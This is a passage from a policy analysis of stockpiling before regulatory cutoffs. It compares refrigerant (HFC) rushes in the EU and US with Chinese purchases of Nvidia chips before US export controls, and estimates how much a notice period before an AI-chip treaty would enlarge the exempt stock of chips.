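At the end of 2020, Congress passed a law to phase down HFCs, and the limits began in January 2022. EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026), a draft with preliminary figures for 2025, shows another rush in 2021. Net supply (production plus imports minus exports, weighted by each gas's warming effect) rose from 309 million tonnes in 2020 to 461 million in 2021, then fell to 255.4 million in 2022, below the limit of 273.5 million. The draft's text gives the 2021 increase as 150 percent, but the table behind it shows 49 percent.

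As in Europe, the gas came from abroad. American production fell from 228 to 188 million tonnes in 2021, while net imports more than tripled, from about 81 to 273 million. Buying in 2021 couldn't raise a company's later allowance either, because the agency based allowances for established producers and importers on data from 2011 to 2019.

The two rushes were almost the same size relative to the limits that followed:

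| Net supply, in million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Year before the rush | 163.5 (2013) | 309 (2020) |
| Last year without a limit | 267.0 (2014) | 461 (2021) |
| First year with a limit | 147.1 (2015) | 255.4 (2022) |
| Limit in that year | 183.1 | 273.5 |
| Increase in the last year without a limit | 63 percent | 49 percent |
| The increase, in months of the new limit | 6.8 | 6.7 |

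Two cases are too few to establish seven months as a rule, and the close match may be a coincidence. But in both, a few months to a year of firm notice was enough for buyers to add at least half a year's normal supply.

US figures also show that companies held 380.3 million tonnes in storage at the end of 2022. The total fell to 348.5 million in 2023, 286.8 million in 2024 and 278.5 million in 2025. These inventories include the ordinary stock that any supplier keeps, and the draft gives no figure for the end of 2021, so we can't tell how much came from the rush. The largest drop came in 2024, when the limit fell by a third, so companies seem to have saved much of their stock until the limit tightened.

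The stock has shrunk more slowly than the limit, so it now covers slightly more time than it did at first. At the end of 2022 it equalled about 17 months of that year's limit. Three years later it was 27 percent smaller but equalled 18 months of the lower limit then in force. The limit will halve in 2029, when the same amount of gas would equal about three years of new supply.

A company that exports HFCs can ask EPA for an allowance to import or produce the same amount, measured by warming effect, even if the exported gas dates from before 2022, when no allowance was needed. In 2025, such gas made up about a quarter of the exports in these requests that had a reported purchase date. The amounts are small so far, about 10 million tonnes over four years, and EPA thinks companies may be exchanging older gases for ones that customers now want. In a chip treaty, however, the same rule would create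 a serious loophole, because a company could stockpile chips before the cutoff, export them later and receive permission to buy the newest model.

### How far the comparison holds for chips

The limits on gases were close to certain by the time of each rush, and holding gas until they began cost little. If interest and storage cost 10 percent of a gas's price per year, buying six months early costs 5 percent. When the limit is certain, buying early is worthwhile if the price rises by more than that. At the 40 percent annual holding cost used earlier for chips, buying six months early is worthwhile only if exemption adds more than 20 percent to a chip's value, and far more if the limit is in doubt. A vague prospect of a treaty should therefore cause a smaller rush for chips than these laws caused for gases. A signed treaty with a cutoff date several months away would remove much of that difference.

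Gases keep almost indefinitely, but the Canadian surpluses and American exports suggest that buyers sometimes stored the wrong kind. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so chip buyers face a greater risk of choosing wrongly if the treaty still lets companies buy newer chips. If it bans newer chips, old ones have less competition, and buyers have less reason to delay for fear of obsolescence.

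Gas is also much easier to store than AI chips. A distributor needs cylinders and a warehouse. Foreign factories supplied almost twice the usual imports to Europe within a year. If a treaty exempted only working chips, buyers would need power and data-centre space by the cutoff, and both take longer to arrange than a delivery of gas.

The most important difference is that people use up the gas. Once a pound of refrigerant replaces a pound that has leaked, it is gone from the stockpile. A chip keeps working for years. Suppose a company buys 100 chips a month and keeps each one for four years, so it has 4,800 running. An extra seven months of purchases would give it 5,500, almost 15 percent more computing power for as long as those chips last. If its purchases had been growing, seven months at the latest rate would add a larger share. A rush of the same length would therefore weaken a limit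 on chips for longer than it weakened the limits on gases, unless the treaty restricted how owners could use the exempt chips.

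## Learning from chip purchases before export controls

Chip buyers have also faced cutoff dates. Since 2019 the United States has repeatedly tightened its export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. These controls require a government licence to ship certain goods to certain buyers. Like the limits on refrigerants, most of them stopped new supply but let buyers keep using the chips that had already arrived.

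The evidence on chip purchases is patchier than the evidence on gases. Much of it comes from reporters' unnamed sources, who usually describe orders, and orders can be far larger than deliveries.

### Huawei before September 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, had sixteen months' warning before a US deadline on chip shipments in September 2020. In May 2019 the US government put it on a list of companies that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. On 15 May 2020 the government extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make to Huawei's designs using American technology. The new rule had a savings clause, which let transactions already under way finish under the old rule, so a factory that had started making a chip by 15 May could ship it until 14 September.

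Huawei started stockpiling well before the final rule. Its 2019 annual report shows inventories rising 73 percent, from 96.5 to 167.4 billion yuan, while revenue rose 19 percent. If inventories had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have reached about 115 billion yuan. The other 52 billion, about $7.5 billion, is a rough measure of the stockpile, though it includes many things besides chips.

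The last months before the cutoff added much less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's most advanced chips, stopped taking Huawei's orders after 15 May. Chinese customers, of which Huawei was by far the largest, provided 21 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2020, 22 percent in the third and 6 percent in the fourth, according to TSMC's quarterly reports. In the third quarter, the last before the cutoff, TSMC's dollar sales to China rose by about a fifth, while its sales to everyone else rose by 15 percent. Huawei couldn't buy much more because the savings clause covered only chips already in production.

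### Two cutoffs in 2023

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print circuits onto chips. In March 2023 the Dutch government announced that some advanced models would need an export licence. The requirement began on 1 September, but until the end of the year ASML could still ship under licences it already held. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 24 percent in the second and 46 percent in the third.

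ASML attributed this apparent rush to a backlog. It said it had been delivering less than half of what Chinese customers ordered, and could catch up because customers elsewhere had postponed their machines. Most of the machines were older models that the new rule didn't cover. China's share was still 49 percent in the first half of 2024, after the cutoff. Some buyers may have feared further controls, but the effect of that fear can't be separated from that of the backlog in the sales figures. ASML's total sales were about €6.7 billion in both the first and third quarters of 2023, so China's purchases rose without an increase in the total.

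After the first US controls on AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with performance just low enough to be legal. Newspapers reported in June 2023 that the US government was considering restricting these chips too, and in mid-October it announced that it would do so from 17 November.

According to *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023), Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had ordered over $5 billion worth of chips for delivery in 2024. Nvidia had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the deadline. But on 24 October it disclosed that the government had made the rules effective immediately, which cut the notice period from 30 days to about a week.

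Nobody has published a figure for how many of the 2024 chips arrived in that week. The $5 billion doesn't measure stockpiling either, because large companies order chips a year ahead anyway. The clearest sign of a rush is that Nvidia tried to move deliveries forward. Sellers can hurry too, as oil owners do in the green paradox, though Nvidia had less to lose than an oil owner. An Nvidia spokesperson told Lim that the company was allocating its advanced chips to customers in the United States and elsewhere, and that the rules would have no meaningful effect in the near term.

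### Memory in 2024 and the H20 in 2025

An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies had been stockpiling this memory since early that year because they expected American export controls. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory in the first half of the year. The United States imposed the controls in December. A treaty that counts only finished AI chips could miss this kind of stockpile, because a company could buy memory before the cutoff and use it in new AI chips later.

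The best-documented rush for finished chips involved Nvidia's H20, an even weaker chip designed for China after the 2023 rules. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing in 2024 in case Washington restricted the H20 too, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, a republished Nikkei Asia report. They asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025 if possible. In early April, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, and shipments stopped.

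Reports differ on the size of the orders. One of KrASIA's sources said the rush orders came to more than $12 billion, with several billion dollars' worth shipped in time. The Information reported orders of at least $16 billion in the first three months of 2025 from a group of companies that included the same three. That is nearly as much as Nvidia's $17 billion in total sales in China over the previous year.

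Nvidia's accounts give a firmer figure for deliveries. In the quarter that began on 27 January 2025, it sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the licence requirement stopped sales. So only about 30 to 40 percent of the reported orders arrived. The share was probably lower for the three companies, because the $4.6 billion includes sales to other customers.

Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for around $12 billion, or an average of $1 billion a month (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia gets a boost from China’s DeepSeek ahead of earnings*). At that pace, sales over the roughly 2.4 months from 27 January to early April would have been $2.4 billion. The remaining $2.2 billion was extra, equal to a little over two months of normal supply. The refrigerant rushes in Europe and the United States were larger, at between six and eight months of normal supply.

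The two-month figure could be too high or too low. The H20 went on sale only during 2024, so its monthly sales were probably already above $1 billion by January, which would make the true excess smaller. Any H20s that companies stockpiled in late 2024 would make it larger.

Many more chips were on their way when the rule came in. Nvidia said in April that it expected a $5.5 billion charge, mainly for H20s it couldn't sell and parts it had committed to buy. So the pipeline was probably about as large as everything Nvidia had delivered that quarter. If a treaty exempted the pipeline as well as installed chips, a rush like this one could add roughly twice as much to the exempt stock as it would if only installed chips were exempt.

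The number of chips bought is also a misleading measure of this rush. According to KrASIA, the H20 has about a tenth of the H100's computing power for training and a fifth for running models. A million H20s would have the computing power of only 100,000 to 200,000 H100s but the memory of 1.2 million, because each H20 has 96 gigabytes and each H100 has 80. The H20's popularity in China suggests that buyers who can't get the fastest chips will stock up on whatever the rules still allow.

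### Fear of a ban, or demand for DeepSeek?

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones, and Chinese companies suddenly needed more chips to run it. Tencent began building DeepSeek's models into WeChat, its messaging app, in February. Healthcare and education companies that had not been big buyers of AI hardware bought servers too.

Nolan reports that in February, Reuters' sources attributed the boom in H20 orders mainly to DeepSeek, not to fear of new rules. But after the April rule, a Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that "every major Chinese tech company had been stockpiling H20 in advance." Both accounts may be self-serving. In February, a supplier or buyer had reason to play down stockpiling, because it might have provoked the US government into acting sooner. After the rule, an executive had reason to sound well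 prepared.

The timing supports both explanations. The three companies started preparing in 2024, before R1 existed, so DeepSeek can't have been the only reason. But the small companies buying DeepSeek servers were probably responding to ordinary demand.

A slump after the deadline helped to show how many truck and gas purchases buyers had moved forward, but it can't show this for chips. The licence requirement would have cut chip sales to almost nothing whether or not anyone had stockpiled, and when Washington reopened sales that summer, Beijing discouraged companies from buying.

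The two motives also reinforce each other. DeepSeek gave Chinese companies immediate work for their H20s, which made buying ahead of a possible ban much less of a financial risk. The executive similarly saw no reason not to buy a chip that was legal and performed well. Buyers would be in the same position if a treaty were negotiated during an AI boom.

### Orders and deliveries in 2026

The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that runs export controls, said it would consider applications to sell H200s to China case by case. China must also approve each shipment's import, as EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) explains, and it has been slow to do so.

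By July, American licences covered more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). Their American licences apparently allowed up to 100,000 each, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*).

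Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026).

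Negotiators of a treaty with a November 2026 cutoff would have had to decide whether to exempt those 600,000 chips. Many had presumably been paid for, but they weren't running anywhere. An exemption based on date of manufacture would have covered another 600,000 H100-equivalents, while one limited to chips already running would have covered none of them.

EconoTimes also reports that by late October a seller in mainland China was quoting about three times the previous year's price for a server with eight H200s. It was only a quote, and demand for AI may also have raised it, but it gives a rough idea of how valuable a chip can become when new supply is blocked. In the earlier example, buying a $30,000 chip six months early cost $6,000. If a limit tripled the chip's value, an exempt chip would gain $60,000 in value, so a 10 percent chance of the limit would cover the cost of buying early.

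The gap between orders and deliveries is even wider for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell to China. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the three companies ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders passed six million, although one source said Nvidia could make at most three million worldwide in 2027. Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10 percent of what they requested.

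Two weeks later the outlook was worse, and buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards, about 1 percent of the orders, over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. One large buyer projected 700,000 deliveries by the end of 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026). That would be about 12 percent of the orders.

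None of these reports mentions a deadline for buying the card, so this isn't a clear case of a rush before a cutoff. Chinese companies want the card because they can't get better ones. The orders may also be inflated, since a buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has a reason to ask for ten times as much. Buyers would have the same incentive before a treaty cutoff, and it would be stronger if orders counted toward the exemption. An exemption for cards on order in November 2026 would have covered six million, while one for cards delivered by early 2027 might cover around 60,000.

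| Chip | Ordered or licensed | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800, 2023 | Over $5 billion for 2024 | No published figure |
| H20, early 2025 | $12 billion to $16 billion | $4.6 billion before the licence rule |
| H200, by August 2026 | Up to 100,000 per company, mostly for use abroad | About 10,000 each to ByteDance and Tencent |
| RTX PRO 5500, late 2026 | About 6 million | Tens of thousands expected by early 2027 |

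The causes of these shortfalls differ. The American government cut off the A800, H800 and H20, Beijing held up the H200, and Nvidia can't make enough of the RTX PRO 5500. So treaty drafters can't expect a standard fraction of orders to arrive by a cutoff. Order totals reported during a future notice period would also be a poor guide to how much computing power buyers were adding.

### The rule of November 2026

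On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security required licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. It skipped the usual period for public comment but gave companies with sales under way 90 days to get a licence, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

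Early reports describe a slowdown rather than the rush those 90 days could have started, though they cover only the first two weeks. *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) quotes a single unnamed industry insider, who said Nvidia had told Dell, Supermicro and other partners that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that rental prices for the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips, were falling and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to rent their capacity.

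The probable reason is that the rule also targets how the chips are used. Chinese internet companies had spent two years building data centres in Southeast Asia, partly to get around American controls. Overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to China now need a licence too, according to Yicai Global, so owners of chips in Malaysia may lose their best customers. Lenders have already delayed a loan extension for one company with a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients.

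The H20 rule blocked new chips without restricting the use of existing ones, which made H20s already in China more valuable. The November rule made some chips in Southeast Asia less valuable, and their owners looked for other uses for them. Both outcomes fit the buyer's rule described earlier, that buying early pays only if the chip will be worth more after the limit. They are also some of the first direct evidence from AI chips that restricting use can discourage a rush, though the halt in shipments would have prevented one anyway.

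### Why a treaty cutoff would be different

Export controls affect buyers in only a few countries, so chip makers can meet a rush from those buyers by delaying other customers' orders, without raising world output. China accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the H20 rush. A chip maker that ships 100 chips a month, 13 of them to China, could double its Chinese shipments before a deadline by sending 26 chips there and 74 instead of 87 to everyone else. The other customers would wait a little longer for 15 percent of their chips, much as some of ASML's customers chose to wait in 2023.

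A treaty cutoff would give American, Chinese and other buyers the same deadline. If they all tried to double their purchases, the chip maker would have orders for 200 chips and still only 100 to ship. No group would be willing to wait, so the chip maker couldn't supply one by delaying another. Prices would rise, and the chips would go to whoever could pay most or had a government able to claim them first. World chip output would limit how many chips the rush could add to the total, even if buyers competed hard for them.

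A rush before a treaty cutoff would also involve far larger sums. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At that rate, it sells $4.6 billion worth of chips, the value of all the H20s delivered before the 2025 rule, in about four days. One extra month of purchases by all its customers would be worth about $36 billion.

Chinese companies also had alternatives once a control took effect. KrASIA reports that they looked into buying Nvidia chips outside China and setting up foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese data-centre companies sped up testing of Huawei's chips. A treaty that covered all the main producers and buyers would remove most of these alternatives. Buyers who missed the cutoff would then have fewer other ways to get chips, so an exempt chip would be worth more than an H20 was in April 2025.

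In 2026, Beijing turned away H200s that Chinese companies wanted because it was reluctant to depend more on American technology. So a government can hold back a rush by its own companies when it has a reason to, but this case is harder to apply to a treaty. Under a treaty that counted all AI chips, Beijing could keep refusing American chips and still want as many Chinese ones as possible installed by the cutoff date.

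## Estimating how many extra chips a notice period would bring

An exemption for existing chips would cover those already delivered when the notice period starts, those that would have arrived before the cutoff anyway, and the extra ones that a rush brings in. If S is the stock at the start, N is ordinary new supply during the notice period, and r is the fraction by which a rush raises that supply, then

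stock at the cutoff = S + N × (1 + r).

Published estimates give reasonable values for S and N. Nobody has measured r for a treaty, but the time it takes to make a chip and find power for it limits how large r can be.

### How many chips exist now

The most detailed public count is *AI Chip Sales*, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports. Epoch put total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Epoch estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were added that year.

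In the last quarter of 2025, the five largest chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, going by the company figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means they double every nine months, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report. At that pace, the four quarters of 2026 would add 5.7, 7.1, 8.9 and 11.3 million, or 33 million altogether. The stock at the end of 2026 would then be

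20 + 33 = 53 million H100-equivalents.

This is a projection from the 2025 total. It implies the stock grew about 2.6-fold in 2026, which matches the growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports for a recent twelve-month period.

The true number could be quite different. Most of Epoch's estimates for particular chips and quarters could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The count leaves out smaller chip designers. It also doesn't subtract retired chips, but that probably matters little, because by this projection almost 90 percent of the stock at the end of 2026 is less than two years old. Epoch compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses 16-bit numbers, but for most chips the two methods give similar ratios.

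Epoch counts chips when they are delivered, whether or not they are running. If installation takes three months, the 11 million chips delivered in the last quarter of 2026 aren't running yet, and the installed base is about 42 million. A treaty that exempted only working chips would therefore leave out about a fifth of the delivered stock, even before any rush to build.

### What limits extra output

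Companies already want more chips than they can get. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. So an exemption would increase the total number of chips in the world only if factories could make more.

Factories first etch the chip's circuits onto silicon wafers, which they cut into logic dies. Then they join the dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates how long before shipment each step happens:

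| What is scarce | Lead time | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | About 16 weeks before shipment | Chips bought |
| High-bandwidth memory | At least 8 weeks before shipment | Chips bought |
| Advanced packaging | About 8 weeks before shipment | Chips bought |
| Power and grid connections | Varies by country, and can add a year or more | Chips running |

A three-month notice period is about 13 weeks, so every chip shipped in that time would contain dies made before the announcement. Packaging would have to start within the first five weeks for a chip to ship before the cutoff. If packaging plants did 20 percent more work in those five weeks, they would add 20 × 5 ÷ 13, or about 8 percent, to the quarter's output, but they would need spare dies and memory to do it. Nvidia and AMD keep stocks of parts and finished chips, and selling those stocks would be the quickest way to meet a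 rush.

With twelve months' notice, a chip maker has time to order more of every input, and wafers are probably the easiest to get. In 2025 the four largest designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic dies, so factories could have shifted production from other customers, such as phone makers. But the same four companies used over 90 percent of the advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. If they had bought the remaining packaging and memory, they could have made at most about 11 percent more chips.

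More output than that requires new packaging and memory plants. Packaging capacity grew from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, so it can almost double in a year. But the projection already counts that expansion as ordinary growth, so a rush would need additional plants. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Memory production may be even harder to expand quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes memory as perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

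One supplier can sometimes increase its shipments very fast. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 65 percent more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power it shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The extra million was about an eighth of what the world was adding each quarter. But dies, memory and packaging have to be ready weeks ahead, so Broadcom must have planned much of this increase earlier, and a surprise announcement wouldn't produce the same jump three months later.

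A 24-month notice period gives suppliers enough time to build plants, but less reason to. If the treaty bans new chips after the cutoff, a packaging line that opens in the twentieth month has four months to earn back its cost. Suppliers might cancel expansions they had already planned, which would make r negative. They would be more willing to invest if the treaty let owners replace worn-out chips, because the plants would still have some work after the cutoff.

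Money may also run short. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that by mid-2026 their capital spending was on course to exceed the cash their businesses bring in. They would have to borrow or cut other spending to pay for a rush.

Power limits how many of the delivered chips can run. A typical AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips do. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, as Broadcom's did on average, a million H100-equivalents need about 0.8 gigawatts. According to Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025* (2026), the real estate firm CBRE counted 6 gigawatts of capacity under construction in North America's main data-centre markets at the end of 2025, slightly down from a year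 earlier. That would power about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, fewer than the projected deliveries for a single quarter in late 2026. Many data centres are being built outside those markets, but the comparison shows why chips could end up in warehouses.

Data-centre companies already have a strong reason to hurry. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) calculated in *The Compute Coalition* that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. Paying double the usual price of electricity would be worthwhile if it meant opening a year sooner. If companies with that much at stake still have to wait for permits and grid connections, the extra value of an exemption probably can't speed them up much.

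### Three, twelve and twenty-four months

Suppose a notice period begins on 1 January 2027, when the stock is 53 million H100-equivalents. If annual additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year without the notice period, they would be 82 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 206 million in 2028.

Earlier cases suggest trying 15 percent of a year's supply for a modest rush and 50 percent for a large one. The H20 rush brought a little over two months' extra supply, or about 17 percent of a year's purchases, and the HFC rushes raised a year's supply by 49 and 63 percent.

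| Notice period | Ordinary new supply (millions) | Delivered by the cutoff, no rush | With 15 percent more supply | With 50 percent more supply | Installed by the cutoff, no rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14 | 67 | 69 | 74 | 53 |
| 12 months | 82 | 135 | 148 | 177 | 107 |
| 24 months | 288 | 341 | 385 | 486 | 271 |

With a year's notice, the modest rush adds 12 million H100-equivalents and raises the exempt stock by 9 percent. Ordinary growth adds 82 million, almost seven times as much. Even the large rush adds only half as much as ordinary growth, and chipmakers probably couldn't get enough packaging and memory for it.

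Shortening the notice period is therefore more effective than preventing the rush. Moving the cutoff from the twelfth month to the ninth would exclude from the exemption 28 million chips that would have arrived even without a rush, more than twice as many as the modest rush adds. If preventing all early buying took three extra months of negotiation, the exempt stock would end up larger than if drafters had accepted the modest rush.

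The 24-month figures are probably too high. At the efficiency of Broadcom's 2026 chips, the new supply for 2028 would need about 165 gigawatts. Leading chips are becoming about 40 percent more efficient each year, which would cut this to about 85 gigawatts, still much more than all the world's AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025. Even in 2027, new supply would need 47 to 66 gigawatts. Power shortages could keep the installed base well below the figures in the last column of the table, and companies that can't switch on their chips may eventually buy fewer.

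Growth may also be slowing already. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, arrive in large numbers. If deliveries in 2027 stayed at the rate projected for late 2026, new supply would be 45 million and the stock would reach 98 million instead of 135 million. That difference of 37 million is three times the size of the modest rush, so a government looking only at total sales would struggle to tell whether a rush was happening.

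Slower growth wouldn't make the rush more important than ordinary purchases, though, because a 15 percent rush would shrink along with them. By the formula, the rush adds more chips than ordinary purchases only when r is greater than 1, which means the rush more than doubles supply. This could happen in a slump. Suppose customers lost interest in AI and planned to buy only 30 million H100-equivalents in 2027, while factories could still make 82 million. An exemption valuable enough to bring the factories back to full production would add 52 million to the 30 million already planned.

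A rush could also grow much larger if buyers turned to chips that don't need the scarce memory and packaging. Graphics cards for gamers and workstations use more common kinds of memory and simpler packaging, and factories have plenty of advanced wafers to make them from. These cards are worse at training large models, but if the exemption counted only operations per second, a buyer could fill warehouses with them to raise its total.

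The wording of the exemption could also reverse the result. If it covered chips on order, factory output would no longer limit r, because buyers can order far more chips than anyone can make, as they did with the RTX PRO 5500. By contrast, if it covered only installed chips and installation took three months, the chips running at the end of a three-month notice period would be the 53 million delivered before it began. Companies could exempt more chips only by installing them faster, not by buying more, and that would add at most the 14 million delivered during those three months.

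### How a rush could change each country's share

Even if world output can't rise, governments and companies can compete for a larger share of it. According to Epoch's records of trade and production, about 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including chips that China makes itself) and the remaining 18 percent or so in other countries. If the same shares apply to the projected stock at the end of 2026, the United States would have 38 million H100-equivalents, China 5 million and other countries about 10 million.

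China's share depends on what one counts. According to Epoch figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 6 percent of the world total. This leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Adding the middle estimate brings the share to about 9 percent. ChinaTalk also counts chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud and arrives at an eighth. A treaty would have to say whether a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents from an American owner counts toward the total for Malaysia, China or the United States, and that choice could change China's baseline by a factor of two.

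Suppose the world makes only its ordinary 82 million H100-equivalents in 2027. The table below shows what happens if China gets its usual 10 percent, if it gets 20 percent at the expense of the United States, and if it gets only 3 percent and the United States takes the rest of China's usual share.

| Delivered by the end of 2027 (millions) | United States | China | Others | US stock divided by China's |
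|---|---|---|---|---|
| China gets 10 percent of new supply | 97 | 14 | 24 | 7 |
| China gets 20 percent | 89 | 22 | 24 | 4 |
| China gets 3 percent | 103 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

The world total is the same in all three cases, but the American lead is three times as large in the last as in the second. A 15 percent rush that every country joined equally would raise every country's stock but leave the ratios unchanged. So for governments that care mainly about their position relative to a rival, how new chips are divided matters far more than how many extra chips factories can make.

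The United States has more control over this division than China does. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, so China can't get 20 percent of new supply without foreign chips, and Washington decides whether most of those can be sold there. Epoch AI estimates that weaker chips designed for China made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's sales when the US allowed them. Their share of computing power was smaller. Now that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, the 3 percent case may be closer to what would happen in 2027 without a treaty. Beijing would have good reason to demand access to foreign chips during the notice period, or to insist on an earlier cutoff.

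A buyer can still take a larger share of a scarce part when the rules allow it. Epoch AI estimates that buyers other than the four largest AI chip designers got about 38 percent of the supply of high-bandwidth memory in the last quarter of 2024, just before the American controls on it. In 2025, those buyers got less than 10 percent. Epoch links the earlier figure to reports of Chinese stockpiling, though it warns that its quarterly estimates are rough.

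Shares can shift just as much without a rush. Chinese companies had about 244,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2024. The sales listed in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 1.6 million worldwide by then, which gives China roughly 15 percent. That is probably a little too high, because the list covers only Nvidia and Google before 2024. Over the next two years China's stock grew almost fivefold, but the rest of the world bought even faster, and China's share fell to about 6 percent. If a treaty had set a cutoff at the end of 2025 with two years' notice, China would have lost more than half its share during the notice period. An earlier cutoff therefore helps countries that are falling behind, at the expense of those pulling ahead.

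If the treaty exempts only working chips, countries that can connect data centres quickly also gain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most attractive places to build, largely because major projects move fastest there, and Germany as the least attractive of the countries they compare. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A government could increase its exempt stock without buying more chips by speeding up permits and grid connections. A company with chips waiting for power in Germany might ship them to the Emirates before the cutoff, which would raise the Emirates' exempt total and lower Germany's.

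## Choosing between an announced, an immediate and a secret date

Ordinary purchases during a notice period would probably add several times as many chips as a rush to beat the cutoff, so drafters gain most by keeping the notice period short. Suppose two governments plan to announce a chip limit on 1 March. They could set the cutoff at 1 September, which gives buyers six months' notice, or at 1 March, which gives none. Their negotiators could also privately agree on 15 January and reveal that date only on 1 March, when it is too late for anyone to act on it.

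### A date everyone knows

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The ban didn't start until 31 March 1976, so both countries could go on testing larger weapons for almost 21 months.

The United States appears to have rushed to test large weapons before the deadline. The US Department of Energy's list of tests gives only a range for the power of most large explosions. In the eighteen months before the signing, the United States carried out one test in a range that starts at 200 kilotons or more. Between the signing and the deadline it carried out about a dozen, seven of them in the first three months of 1976. The last two took place on 17 March, two weeks before the ban. The deadline is the most likely reason that seven such tests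 took place so close together, although American laboratories were developing new warheads anyway and would have tested some of them without a treaty.

The Soviet record is less clear. The Soviet Union set off several explosions far above 150 kilotons on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1974 and 1975, but it had set off even larger ones there in 1973.

A nuclear test is more like a training run than like a chip, because whoever conducts it keeps what they learned after the ban begins. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues exempts existing models, so AI developers would have the same reason to finish big training runs before it took effect.

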